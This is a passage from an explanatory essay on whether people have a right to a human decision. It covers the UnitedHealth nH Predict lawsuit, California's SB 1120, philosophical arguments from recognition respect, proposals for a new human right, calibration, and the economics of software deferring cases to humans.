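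The plaintiffs also allege that managers told staff to keep stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length and disciplined those who deviated. If the target applied to each patient, staff would have less than five hours' leeway on a predicted stay of 20 days. If it applied to averages, staff could give one patient longer only by sending others home sooner.

The success rate of appeals doesn't establish the software's error rate, which the plaintiffs put at 90 per cent because they believe that more than nine in ten appeals succeed. They also estimate that only 0.2 per cent of patients appeal, a figure from a study of a different kind of insurance plan. On these numbers, 20 of every 10,000 refused patients would appeal and 18 would win, but the 9,980 refusals that weren't appealed could be nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Outside reviewers also sided with the company in several of the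 plaintiffs' cases. They restored Kell's coverage in September 2023 but upheld a new refusal two weeks later, when she still could not walk.

A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after 2019, when the insurer began using naviHealth and its nH Predict software. But naviHealth also supplied staff and procedures, so the software may not explain the whole increase.

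UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning tool. According to the company, about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, use it to prepare for patients' discharge. They may approve care, but only naviHealth's roughly 122 doctors may refuse it. The company says these doctors examine each patient's records and do not rely on the prediction. It accepts, however, that coordinators use nH Predict to help choose when to review whether a patient such as Kell still needs care.

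In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the breach of contract claims continue because UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The plaintiffs argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that they overpaid for their plans because the company used software instead of the review it had promised. Their claim to a human decision rests on the contract, so an insurer that had not promised human review would not face it.

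No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true, and UnitedHealth Group again denies the central ones in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota requires the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its makers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, but not the source code. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial around December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because in its September *Scheduling Order* (2026) the court told both sides to propose new deadlines. It also let UnitedHealth add a new defence, that courts may not second-guess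 premiums filed with a regulator. Patients of another insurer, Humana, make similar accusations about the same software in *Plaintiffs' First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023).

### Laws that leave refusals to clinicians

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in September 2024. Under the law, insurers may use software when they review requests for care, but the software may not decide whether the care is medically necessary (Tobey, Birrane and Kopans, 2024, *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*). This gives patients a legal guarantee of what UnitedHealth's members say they paid for.

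Since 1 January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified professional to review any refusal, delay or change of care on grounds of medical necessity. The reviewer needs expertise in the specific clinical issue, according to Cohen Healthcare Law's *California's "Physicians Make Decisions Act" Regulates the Use of AI*. California's later law on dismissals contains no such requirement. An insurer's software must also take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances, according to Proskauer's *This New Year, California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*. A health plan that wilfully breaks these rules commits a crime, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill.

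Supporters gave two kinds of reason for the law. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote it, argued in a press release from his office that an algorithm "does not fully know and understand a patient's medical history and needs". This argument about accuracy weakens as software gets better at reading medical records. West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance claims* (2025) connects the law with public anger at refusals that "lack human empathy", a complaint that better software would not obviously resolve.

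Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2025, according to the American Medical Association. Maryland requires insurers to report every quarter whether they used AI in refusing care, and to base decisions on the patient's own history, not group datasets. The second requirement, read literally, would rule out every predictive tool, since all of them learn from group data. Regulators will probably accept the use of group data as long as insurers also consider the patient's own record.

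These laws would probably not have helped Lokken or Kell even if they had lived in the states that passed them, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans.

### Susienka's argument from recognition

Arguments about an algorithm's mistakes may not capture everything that people object to. Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024), in *The Technology of Outrage*, suggest that heated disputes about biased algorithms mask deeper concerns about personhood and dehumanisation. Christine Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, turns a concern of this kind into an argument:

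1. Everyone is entitled to recognition respect, the respect owed to a person simply for being a person.
2. When a decision gravely affects someone's life, recognition respect requires that somebody bear its moral weight. That person must understand what the decision means for this individual, endorse it and take responsibility for it.
3. Only a moral agent can do this, and AI systems are not moral agents of the right kind. They have no self-consciousness or emotions, and they don't share human vulnerability.
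4. If software makes the decision and an employee only reports it, nobody bears the weight. The patient has therefore not received recognition respect, even if every expert would have decided the same way.

Susienka concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and she wants public debate to settle which ones. She accepts that using AI might sometimes be the best option overall, as long as people admit what they are giving up.

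The term "recognition respect" comes from a 1977 article by the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who distinguished it from appraisal respect. Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's merits, such as a surgeon's skill, and people can gain or lose it. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person when deciding how to act. A patient who insults the nurses and skips his exercises may not earn anyone's esteem, but the doctor reviewing his case still has to give weight to his recovery.

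Darwall's concept alone does not establish the second step. An insurer's managers might give full weight to the fact that patients are persons, and therefore choose software because it makes fewer mistakes. Susienka needs the further claim that respecting each patient requires somebody to consider her case. She bases this claim on the duties of particular roles. A doctor has duties to her patients, and a judge to the defendant in his courtroom, and neither can fulfil those duties by passing on a program's result.

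An insurer's doctor is a harder case because he has usually never met the patient and works for the company that would have to pay. Kell's own doctor had recommended about three months of nursing care, but the insurer's doctor had a power over her care that her own doctor lacked, and the insurer had told her that physicians would use it. That seems enough to give him some duty to her, though perhaps a weaker one than her own doctor's.

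The second step also seems to apply to approvals. If software grants a patient another month of care, nobody bears the weight of that decision either, yet few patients would feel wronged. Perhaps people owe this kind of attention mainly to those they are about to make worse off. The argument would then support rules like California's, which focus on refusals.

### The same argument about weapons

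Lawyers and philosophers had already made this argument about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, presented a prominent version to the Human Rights Council in 2013. He asked whether it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they obeyed the laws of war and saved lives on average. The objection is that a person killed this way dies without any human having considered whether he should.

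Susienka draws on a later version of this argument by Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), who held that moral judgment requires abilities robots could not have even in principle, such as moral imagination or the ability to see certain facts as moral considerations. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2023), Solove and Matsumi make a more cautious claim about civilian decisions. They think algorithms are not yet ready to handle the emotional and moral side of decisions about people, and might never be.

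The main objection is that people at war often kill without considering their victims either. A crew that fires a missile at a barracks 500 kilometres away doesn't know who is asleep inside. If an autonomous weapon wrongs a sleeping soldier because nobody thought about him, the missile crew seems to wrong him in the same way. Defenders of the argument can reply that the crew could at least have refused to fire. But then the soldier gets only the possibility of being considered, which is much less than they said he was owed.

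The dignity argument is more convincing when applied to nursing home coverage than to warfare. An insurer has a duty to its member, knows her name, and can usually take a day to consider her case, whereas a missile crew has no duty of care to the enemy and may have only seconds to act. The insurer therefore has less excuse for giving her no individual attention.

### A doctor with thirty files left

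Suppose an insurer's doctor has 30 files left at the end of her shift. She reads a one-line summary and refuses to extend care for a woman who lives alone and cannot walk. A human made this decision, but nobody considered what going home would mean for the patient. By Susienka's standard, the doctor failed to show the patient recognition respect, much as software would have.

Susienka could answer that the doctor was capable of doing better, much as Tasioulas says that human judges offer the hope of an answerable decision. But the patient does not benefit from attention her doctor could have paid and didn't. The argument therefore supports a right to a person's serious attention. If Susienka is right about AI, that requires a human decision, but a human decision does not guarantee it.

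She also doubts that having a human sign off on a machine's decision is enough, and quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that reviewers may become "moral crumple zones", there mainly to take the blame.

A law that requires a licensed doctor cannot make her care about the patient, but it can make her more likely to pay attention. Legislators could require insurers to name the doctor who refused care, as Kell wanted, and require that doctor to speak to the patient or her family before signing. A doctor who has to telephone the family will probably read the file first. The call could also improve the decision, because she may learn, for example, that the patient's flat is on the fourth floor and the lift is broken.

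### Making the decision and communicating it

Susienka thinks the person who appreciates what is at stake should both make the decision and communicate it. Considering the two tasks separately helps show what each contributes.

Suppose one patient's doctor spends an hour on her file, worries about it all evening, and refuses further care. She receives a standard letter. Software makes the same decision about another patient, but a nurse then sits down with him, explains the reasons, listens to his fears and arranges help at home. Susienka's argument implies that only the second patient misses out on a human decision, but he may well feel more respected than the first, who has no way of knowing that anybody worried about her.

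The second patient might change his mind if he learned that the nurse could not have altered the decision, whatever he told her. He would still have reason to be grateful for her kindness, but he had thought his answers might affect the outcome. This suggests that recognition requires a listener with the power to act on what she hears.

If so, software could make the first assessment without wronging anybody. The nurse could visit before the refusal took effect, with authority to cancel it, and sign her decision. She would need to use her own judgment, since a nurse who cancelled nothing for fear of missing a target would again be only a messenger. An insurer could also improve its letters at little cost. Lokken's letter gave a conclusion and mentioned a discharge plan. He would have had more reason to feel considered if a named doctor had explained how he could manage at home with his injured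 leg.

### Recognition or fewer mistakes

Suppose 1,000 patients ask to stay in nursing care for another month, and that doctors would wrongly refuse 60 of them and software 20. Before anyone decides, a patient's risk of a wrongful refusal is 6 per cent with the doctors and 2 per cent with the software. Being sent home too early can be very serious. According to the complaint, the plaintiff Carol Clemens fell three days after UnitedHealth's refusal forced her to go home, and was soon in hospital with a brain bleed.

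Many patients would probably choose the software. The 40 additional people whom the doctors refuse could also complain of disrespect. Taking someone's life seriously includes trying hard to get their case right, and an insurer that knowingly uses the less accurate method is not obviously doing that. Susienka grants that some people may prefer AI, for instance because human officials have treated them with prejudice, and she would not stop them from choosing it. But she thinks such preferences should prompt reflection. A 2021 poll found that more than half of Europeans would support replacing some legislators with AI, and she suspects that this reflects divisions and mistrust between people, which more AI would not repair.

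Health insurance can avoid much of this trade-off. Software could approve care by itself, and a doctor could review every refusal with the power to reverse it, so everyone who is denied care would still get a person's attention. Suppose the software refuses 200 of the 1,000 patients, 20 of them wrongly. The doctor can reverse some of those 20 wrongful refusals but cannot add new ones, because she never sees the approved cases. If she is too generous, the insurer pays for some care that patients did not need, and premiums may rise.

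An unnecessary month of nursing care, unlike a wrongful release on bail, costs mostly money. So if an insurer says it cannot afford to have doctors consider refusals properly, regulators can check that claim against its budget. Spending half an hour on each of 200 refusals would take doctors 100 hours. At an assumed 150 dollars an hour, that would cost 15,000 dollars, about what Lokken's family paid for a little over a month of care.

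### An AI that could bear moral weight

Susienka sees no reason to expect that AI systems will become capable of self-reflection and recognition. Purves and his co-authors made the stronger claim that robots cannot, even in principle, have moral judgment. If either view is right, the dignity argument will still apply to better software. But both views depend on disputed questions about minds, which a system's behaviour may not settle. A model could write a moving letter to Kell whether or not it understood her situation, and Susienka warns that people who form attachments to chatbots may be deceived about whether the chatbots understand them.

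If an AI system could bear moral weight, the third step of Susienka's argument would fail. A patient would receive recognition from someone, though not from a human being, and the right would be to a decision by a moral agent. Susienka says that even then, it would be questionable to pass our responsibilities to an agent that lacks the obligations human beings have to one another.

It is unclear how much this adds in the case of an insurer. The company's doctor is a stranger to Kell, and his obligations to her come largely from his job. If an AI system could have obligations at all, it might acquire them in the same way. One reply is that the doctor shares her vulnerability because he may one day need nursing care himself. This faces the same difficulty as role-reversibility, since a young doctor with a rich family may never depend on an insurer's decision. An AI system that could feel the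 weight of a refusal would raise a further moral problem, because the insurer might make it issue thousands of refusals a day.

### What delegation does to the people who delegate

Susienka also claims that people who hand over grave decisions degrade their own dignity. She draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that people in a democracy need a sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. On her account, people keep this sense and the abilities that go with it by making hard decisions and feeling how serious they are. Someone who has to apply a rule to a particular person is also more likely to ask whether the rule is good. A doctor who tells ten families a month that their father must leave may conclude that the insurer's standard is too strict and press the company to change it, but she may never think about the standard if software sends the letters.

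This is plausible, but it depends on how people respond to such work. After several years of refusals, a doctor might stop noticing the families. She might learn more about the standard from a monthly report on how many patients fell within a week of going home than she did from the conversations. The claim also needs a limit, since people delegate many important tasks without losing dignity. For example, a doctor does not usually degrade herself by letting a machine calculate the dose of a dangerous drug.

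The allegations against UnitedHealth describe a clearer case of degradation than free delegation. If managers disciplined coordinators who departed from the predicted length of stay, a nurse who thought a patient needed another week had to act against her judgment or risk her job. She would have talked to the family, and perhaps taken their anger, without having effective responsibility for the result. An insurer could fix this and keep the software by giving her real authority to depart from the prediction.

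Susienka's two claims also protect different people. If Kell prefers software, she can give up her own claim to recognition, but not other people's interest in having doctors and citizens who are used to taking responsibility. So the second claim, if true, is a reason to require human decisions even for patients who do not want them. Susienka's willingness to let people choose an AI judge fits her first claim much better than her second.

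## A new human right or a right to a better decision

If respect for persons requires a human decision, it requires one for everyone, not only for customers of European banks and members of Californian health plans. The right to a human decision would then be a human right. Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, thinks it is becoming one. Aziz Huq thinks no argument supports a general right to a human decision, and that people should demand better machine decisions instead.

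### Shany's three tests

In *From digital rights to international human rights*, Shany lists three features that distinguish a human right from an ordinary legal one. It belongs to every human being, nobody can lose it through their status or conduct, and it obliges states to act, including by protecting people from companies. A human right need not be absolute. A right to a human decision also would not force anyone to accept a human decision-maker, just as a person with an inalienable right to speak may stay silent.

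Shany studied how lawmakers and campaigners have won recognition for new human rights in the past, and found three kinds of justification:

- Moral claims: the right protects something important for everyone, which justifies imposing duties on others.
- Analysis of the problem: there is a real problem, and the benefits of recognising the right outweigh the costs.
- Political support: many different countries back the right.

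Shany (2023), in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, calls these criteria "mostly descriptive". A proposal that meets them resembles earlier ones that succeeded, but it might still be a bad idea.

The moral claims are the easiest to find. Lawmakers have objected that automated decisions can be arbitrary and discriminatory, that nobody answers for them, and that they shut people out of decisions about their own lives. Shany (2025), in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill*, thinks the new right would fit among existing human rights because they protect equality, due process and dignity. He adds that AI systems cannot feel empathy or regard someone as more than a collection of data points. He suggests that this could justify rules about whether machines should have authority over people at all, as well as how they use it.

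On the second test, Shany points to AI's rapid spread and uncertain effects, with particular concern about courts and police use of facial recognition. These are reasons to worry about AI, but a cost-benefit analysis also has to count the harms of human decisions. If officials wrongly refuse more people than software would, those refusals count against a right to a human decision.

The third test is the hardest. Besides the European laws, Shany cites consumer laws in some American states and China's 2021 data protection law, which lets people reject a purely automated decision that significantly affects them. An African Union convention that includes a right to a human decision took effect in June 2023, with 15 states taking part. By December 2023, 31 states had ratified a revised Council of Europe convention with a similar right, seven short of the number it needed to take effect.

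These laws differ more than the list suggests. Shany accepts that they vary in which decisions they cover, how much a human must do, and whether they ban automated decisions or let people opt out or appeal. The Council of Europe's convention protects people from significant automated decisions made "without having his or her views taken into consideration". A program that read a loan applicant's letter and took account of it might arguably meet that requirement.

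The EU's 2022 declaration on digital rights is also weaker than it looks. The presidents of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council signed it, which the Commission cites as evidence of high political commitment. They promised human supervision of algorithms that affect people's safety and fundamental rights. But the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the Commission had conceded that some principles in the draft were not "directly enforceable". Supervising a system also involves much less than deciding each case. A bank's managers supervise its software if they read a monthly report on refusals, even if nobody opens an applicant's file.

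In 2023 Shany acknowledged that lawmakers did not usually claim broad international support for the right, but he expected this to change. Some governments have since moved away from such a right. The US government has abandoned the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which promised people human alternatives to automated systems. Britain has replaced its general ban with a right to human intervention after the decision, and Germany has made an exception for credit scoring. In his 2025 paper, Shany recommends starting with a non-binding international text, which is probably as much as present support allows.

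### Whether existing rights are enough

The legal scholars Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Abrusci, in *The questionable necessity of a new human right*, doubt that this right is needed. They argue that data protection, discrimination and human rights law already applies to automated decisions, and that the real problem is poor enforcement. In *Automated Decision-Making and the Challenge of Implementing Existing Laws* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), they point out that a new law takes years to negotiate and bring into force, by which time the technology may have changed. Courts and scholars then have to work out what the law means, and they still disagree about privacy after decades.

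In *AI*, a version for general readers, Abrusci and Mackenzie-Gray Scott use the example of a hiring algorithm that Amazon developed, which gave women lower scores than equally qualified men. Discrimination law already forbids this, so a rejected woman mainly needs evidence and a regulator willing to act. Abrusci and Mackenzie-Gray Scott want governments to require impact assessments, human supervision and a working complaints process.

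Abrusci and Mackenzie-Gray Scott's argument is strong where an automated decision does identifiable harm. It works less well for the loan applicant who was correctly refused. Suppose she lives in a country with no equivalent of Article 22, and the bank used accurate data lawfully and did not discriminate. Existing law, however well enforced, gives her no claim to a human decision. A new right would fill a gap only if she has a moral claim to one. So the dispute about new law depends on the philosophical question they hoped to avoid.

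In Europe, existing law covers automated decisions so well partly because it already includes the disputed right. The British reform shows how easily a legislature can narrow such a right when it exists only in a statute. Recognizing it as a human right would make it harder to narrow, which is an advantage if the right is sound. But if machines come to decide more accurately and fairly than people, recognition could make a harmful rule difficult to remove.

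In reply, Shany also warns against stretching old treaties to cover problems their drafters never considered, and he thinks companies need more specific standards than general principles provide. Both points support some new international text, but that text could just as well contain a right to an explanation or to an effective appeal. Many human rights advocates also fear "rights inflation", in which each new right makes the existing ones seem less important.

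### Huq's case against a general right

Huq considers four possible grounds for the right: greater accuracy, the affected person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the state's duty to give reasons and judge people individually, and wider effects on society. He concludes that none of them supports a general right. His argument concerns decisions by the state that give people benefits or coerce them, so it applies more directly to a welfare office than to a bank.

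Huq begins by questioning whether any decision is made by a machine alone. People choose the type of model, select and label the data, correct the results during training, and maintain the system afterwards. If any human involvement were enough, every decision would satisfy the right. He therefore interprets the right as requiring a human to exercise judgment after the software has classified a particular person. Defenders of the right have to explain why human judgment matters more at that point than during the system's design.

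They have a good answer. The engineers had never heard of the applicant, so they could not consider anything unusual about her or give her the recognition that Susienka thinks she is owed. Huq himself discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. Nobody found the mistake until an official looked into her case. The software's makers would not have known about Taylor, however carefully they had designed it. But this answer supports having a human decide only if a machine could not have looked into her case equally well.

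Huq also doubts that human decisions are more dignified. A welfare applicant may have to describe her failures to a hurried stranger who dislikes her, and she might prefer a computer program that cannot look down on her. This is a good reason to let her choose the program, but a weaker reason to refuse a human decision to someone who wants one.

The fourth ground includes several social benefits that might come from keeping humans involved:

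- Restraint: human decisions take time and money, which discourages the state from using its power too often. Huq mentions armed drones, which a government might use more freely if nobody had to authorise each strike.
- Vigilance: a requirement to think about cases could stop officials from trusting software too much.
- Power: automation may favour governments and large companies, which have the data and computers, over everyone else.
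- Legal change: a program needs a fully specified goal, whereas officials and judges can adapt the law as they apply it.

The time human review takes might have been a useful restraint on Michigan's unemployment fraud system, which made roughly 40,000 accusations. If an official had had to spend half an hour on each, the state would have needed about 20,000 hours and would probably have accused fewer people.

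Huq replies that there are other ways to get these benefits. Audits can keep officials vigilant, and breaking up concentrations of power would do more than giving isolated individuals a right that few will use. He also notes that restraint is only desirable when the activity is harmful; approving welfare claims more slowly, for example, protects no one.

He is right that these are mostly benefits to the public, so they do not show that any one person has a claim to a human decision. A legislature could still limit the number of fraud accusations by requiring human approval for them.

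### Human and machine accuracy

When Huq wrote in 2020, much of the evidence came from American criminal justice. He cites a study of bail by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues as evidence that software makes fewer mistakes than judges. In a 2016 study of domestic violence cases, Richard Berk and colleagues estimated that using machine forecasts to decide whom to release could cut reoffending from 20 per cent to 10.

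Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so researchers making such estimates have to infer it from released defendants with similar records. If judges jailed some people for good reasons that the records omit, such as a threat made in court, the software will look better than it is. Some critics also doubt that anyone can reliably predict violence by a particular person.

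In 2005 the US Supreme Court stopped treating the federal sentencing guidelines, a simple set of rules for calculating punishment, as binding. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled. Some studies also found larger racial disparities. This is good evidence that rules make judges more consistent, but not that they make sentences more accurate, since a rule can be consistently too harsh.

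More recent results also favour machines, at least where there is a right answer. GPT-5 applied the law more reliably than federal judges in Posner and Saran's test, and most of the professionals in the European Commission's experiment would have done better if they had followed the software.

Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that people add so little because they mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow an AI system's advice least when they need it most. A benefits officer who thinks a case is obvious will see no reason to consider a program's conflicting recommendation, even though the conflict may mean she has missed something. Himmelreich concludes that decision-makers who know they have this weakness should commit in advance to following the AI. Doing so would improve accuracy if the AI is right more often than they are when its recommendation differs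 from their judgment, but it would also have stopped the official who helped Catherine Taylor from doing so.

Accuracy is a less useful standard when people disagree about what the right decision is. Huq would therefore keep machines out of decisions that have a moral element, and out of those where the state lacks good data or a definite outcome to predict. He presented these limits as technical, because the software of 2020 could find patterns but could not reason about what someone deserved. Language models can now write arguments about what someone deserves. Anyone who still wants humans to make such decisions therefore needs a moral reason, and Huq has rejected most of those proposed.

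### What calibration guarantees

Huq's alternative is a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a tool is calibrated if each probability it gives matches how often the predicted event happens among the people given that probability. For example, the event should happen for 60 per cent of the people given a 60 per cent risk.

Suppose a tool estimates the risk that defendants will miss their court date. Of 1,000 defendants, it gives 800 a risk of 10 per cent and 200 a risk of 60 per cent. It is calibrated if releasing them all would result in 80 of the first group and 120 of the second missing court. A tool that gave everyone a risk of 20 per cent would also be calibrated, since 200 of the 1,000 would miss court. But it would be useless for deciding whom to release, so a good tool must also distinguish higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones.

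Suppose the court jails everyone with a score of 60 per cent. One of the 200 is a woman who has never missed an appointment, but her score was based on the record of someone with the same name. Her own record would have given her a score of 10 per cent. Her presence lowers the expected rate in the high-risk group from 60 per cent to 59.75, a difference too small for an audit to detect, so the tool still counts as well calibrated. She may lose her job while she is in jail, and because she is there, nobody will find out that she would have come to court.

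Calibration also permits large differences between groups. Suppose the same tool scores 1,000 people from each of two groups, and people in Group B miss court more often, perhaps because fewer of them have cars.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 60 per cent (jailed) | 200 | 600 |
| Jailed, but would have come to court | 80 | 240 |
| Score of 10 per cent (released) | 800 | 400 |
| Released, and come to court | 720 | 360 |
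| Share of reliable people who are jailed | 80 of 800, or 10 per cent | 240 of 600, or 40 per cent |

The scores are accurate for both groups, yet a reliable person in Group B is four times as likely to go to jail. Huq accepts that the usual measures of error cannot all be equal between the groups at once, and he treats this as a problem of equality rather than accuracy. He adds that human judges can produce the same unequal pattern while making more mistakes overall. Someone still has to decide which inequality is worse, because that cannot be worked out from the statistics.

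Huq uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians do. At a minimum, he wants a tool that does not rely on flawed training data and meets common industry standards. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, although he says working out what this requires will take more research. Relying on industry standards is a weak point, because an industry whose products are all poor would meet its own standards.

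The broader definition could help the woman in jail, since due process might entitle her to have her record corrected. She would still need a way to report the mistake and a person or machine with the power to release her. Huq worries that appeals create new errors, but his right would have to include a good individual appeal, even if a machine heard it. She would also struggle to enforce the rest of the right alone, because she cannot tell from one score whether a tool is calibrated, though a regulator with thousands of results could.

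### Calls for a machine decision

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, writes in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* that calls for human decisions may eventually give way to calls for machine ones. He observes that people already like some services without human staff. Buyers and sellers on eBay can resolve disputes through an automated system, and those who do are apparently more likely to return to the site than people who never have a dispute.

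That comparison may show only that frequent traders have more disputes and would have come back anyway. A disagreement over a second-hand camera is also a poor guide to what people want when they might lose their home. Coglianese is more convincing about public offices that keep people waiting for years or treat them coldly, because the realistic alternative to a machine there is a slow or unsympathetic official.

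In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using software that was highly effective at finding dangerous water pipes. It went back to human decisions and found defective pipes at a much lower rate. The city had to deal with the residents' distrust, but that distrust did not make the human method better at protecting them from unsafe water.

If Coglianese is correct, a right to a human decision could become less popular without becoming less justified. Most people might waive it while a minority still valued it, just as most defendants plead guilty without making the right to a trial pointless. Shany himself suggests the beginnings of an opposite right in his 2025 paper, where he writes that patients might rely on the right to the highest attainable standard of health to insist on AI that outperforms doctors. A patient could then have a claim to both an accurate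 machine diagnosis and a discussion of the treatment with a human.

### People before, after and above the decision

Jeremias Adams-Prassl, an Oxford professor who specialises in employment law, criticises the right for a different reason from Huq's. He wants to protect human agency (people's ability to influence the systems that govern them) and thinks a right to a human decision does this badly. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, he concludes that the right has "failed on all counts", from accuracy to dignity.

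His earlier work was less severe. Adams-Prassl (2023), in *Regulating Algorithms at Work*, proposed human involvement at four points:

- In the loop: a ban on fully automated dismissals.
- After the loop: a right to a meaningful review of the decision.
- Before the loop: a duty to inform and consult workers.
- Above the loop: assessments of the system's effects.

The EU adopted several of the proposals by Adams-Prassl's team in the Platform Work Directive. He now puts more weight on the other three points. The Institute for the Future of Work has published a similar proposal, which warns that forcing humans into the loop at every point "may well be counterproductive".

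Uber's fraud checks show the advantage of acting earlier. Suppose software flags 1,000 drivers a month, 300 of them only because they cancelled rides at passengers' request. A reviewer who catches two-thirds of these mistakes still leaves 100 drivers wrongly blocked every month. If Uber had consulted drivers before introducing the system, they could have explained the problem, and the company could have changed the rule and prevented all 300 mistakes. Abrusci and Mackenzie-Gray Scott make a similar case for consulting workers about surveillance, so that its designers allow for people's need to eat, rest and use the toilet.

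Some uses of software should be banned rather than better supervised. Adams-Prassl (2026), in *Regulating AI at Work*, recommends prohibiting certain kinds of monitoring, depending on the context and purpose. If employers may not collect data to predict who will join a union, workers don't have to rely on a reviewer to notice that such data influenced a dismissal.

But consultation cannot cover every case in advance. If a thief steals a driver's phone and uses her account, she needs a person to consider her case after the software has flagged it. Adams-Prassl's proposal allows for this through review after the loop, so he keeps some form of the right to a human decision. In the University of Oxford's *The algorithmic boss*, he says that having a human in the loop is perhaps "a good start" but often won't work.

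He is also too harsh in calling Article 22 a complete failure. It has rarely given anyone a thoughtful human decision, but OQ and CK used it to obtain explanations of their scores, and the Dutch authority used it to fine Uber. A right can force companies to disclose how they make decisions even if it does little to improve individual ones.

Consultation works best in workplaces, where people know which system manages them and may have a union to speak for them. Loan applicants and defendants usually encounter the system once, don't know one another, and learn what is wrong with it only after a decision goes against them. Consumer groups and public defenders could take part on their behalf, but the law would have to give them access to the system and enough money to examine it.

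## AI systems that decide, defer or escalate

Even if drivers, consumer groups or public defenders influence a system before it handles its first case, someone must still decide which later cases go to a person. Developers can build part of that decision into the software by programming the system to defer or escalate. A system defers when it hands a whole decision to a person, and escalates when it asks someone for approval, information or review before continuing.

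Deferral and escalation could each give an affected person a human decision, but research on deferral mostly aims to get more cases right, and rules on escalation mostly protect whoever is using the system.

### When handing over a case pays

Suppose a bank's software approves or refuses loans, and a loan officer can take over any application. Let *p* be the chance that the software gets a particular case wrong, and *q* the chance that the officer would. An error costs *L*, and the officer's time costs *c*. If the software decides, the expected cost is *pL*. If the officer decides, it is *qL* for her errors plus *c* for her time. The software should therefore defer when

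*pL* > *qL* + *c*

Suppose an error costs 1,000 euros, a review costs 20 euros, and the officer is wrong 8 per cent of the time. Deferring a case to her then costs 80 + 20 = 100 euros on average, so the software should defer only when *p*, its own probability of error, is above 0.10. At 0.09 the officer would be slightly more accurate, but deferring would save only 10 euros in expected errors and add 20 euros for the review.

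The result depends on whose losses count. Dividing the rule by *L* gives *p* > *q* + *c*/*L*. An employer with far more good applicants than jobs may lose only 10 euros by wrongly rejecting one of them. With the same *q* and *c*, the threshold becomes 0.08 + 2 = 2.08, and since no probability can exceed 1, the software would never defer. The employer could truthfully say that its system hands over every case where a human decision is worth the cost, even though a rejected applicant might have lost a year's wages.

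Deferring too often can make deferral less useful, because the officer's error rate can also rise with her workload. If a longer queue raises *q* from 0.08 to 0.12, the threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.14.

### Putting a price on a human decision

So far the rule gives a human decision no value beyond the errors it prevents. Someone who thinks it has value of its own could add an amount *v* to the cost of letting the software decide:

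*pL* + *v* > *qL* + *c*

If the software has a 3 per cent chance of error, the expected cost of its errors is 30 euros, compared with 100 euros for handing over the case. It should then defer only if *v* is more than 70 euros.

Someone who believes in a right to a human decision would refuse to set a value for *v*. Suppose the bank sets it at 50 euros, which lowers the threshold to 0.05. An applicant whose case has a 6 per cent chance of error gets a loan officer, while one with a 4 per cent chance does not, only because her case is easier for software to classify. Yet a refusal may affect both equally, and each has the same claim to have a person consider it.

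A rise in the bank's staff costs could also defeat her claim to a human decision, even if her own circumstances stayed the same. If the price of a review rose from 20 to 60 euros, *v* would have to exceed 110 euros for her to see a loan officer at a 3 per cent chance of error.

One can refuse to set a price on a human decision and still accept that the right to one can be outweighed. A passenger's report that a driver is drunk is a good reason to postpone the human decision, but saving a few euros is not, even if the company does so 10,000 times.

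Budgeting for human reviewers does not make the right to a human decision depend on its cost, though an economist might reply that every such budget sets a price anyway. Germany's lawmakers, for example, estimated the cost of each objection to a credit score at the equivalent of 8.50 euros. A person whose objection takes an hour is still entitled to a human decision, but under the pricing rule she would be the first to lose it.

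In software, a right to a human decision would work as a limit on the deferral rule. The bank could have a person decide every refusal, whatever *p* is, and use the rule for the remaining choices, such as which approvals to check and which refusals the officer should spend an hour on.

### Learning to defer

Cases that software is likely to get wrong may be difficult for people too. Suppose software has a 15 per cent chance of error on each of two loan applications, an error costs 1,000 euros, and a loan officer's review costs 20 euros. The first application is from a gardener whose irregular income makes the software less reliable, but an officer who reads his bank statements would be wrong only 5 per cent of the time. The second depends on whether a new restaurant will survive, and the officer would be wrong 20 per cent of the time. Deferring to the officer reduces the expected cost from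 150 euros to 70 for the gardener's application but raises it from 150 to 220 for the restaurant's.

A system that defers whenever it is unsure would hand over cases that a human would decide no better, along with those that a human would decide better. "Learning to defer" is a method of training software to tell the two apart. Developers collect past cases in which they know both the correct answer and what a human decided. The software learns to predict the answer and to recognise the kinds of case in which the human tends to do better. David Madras and two colleagues at the University of Toronto proposed the method in 2018 and found that it could make the combined decisions of software and human more accurate and less biased, even when the human was inconsistent or prejudiced.

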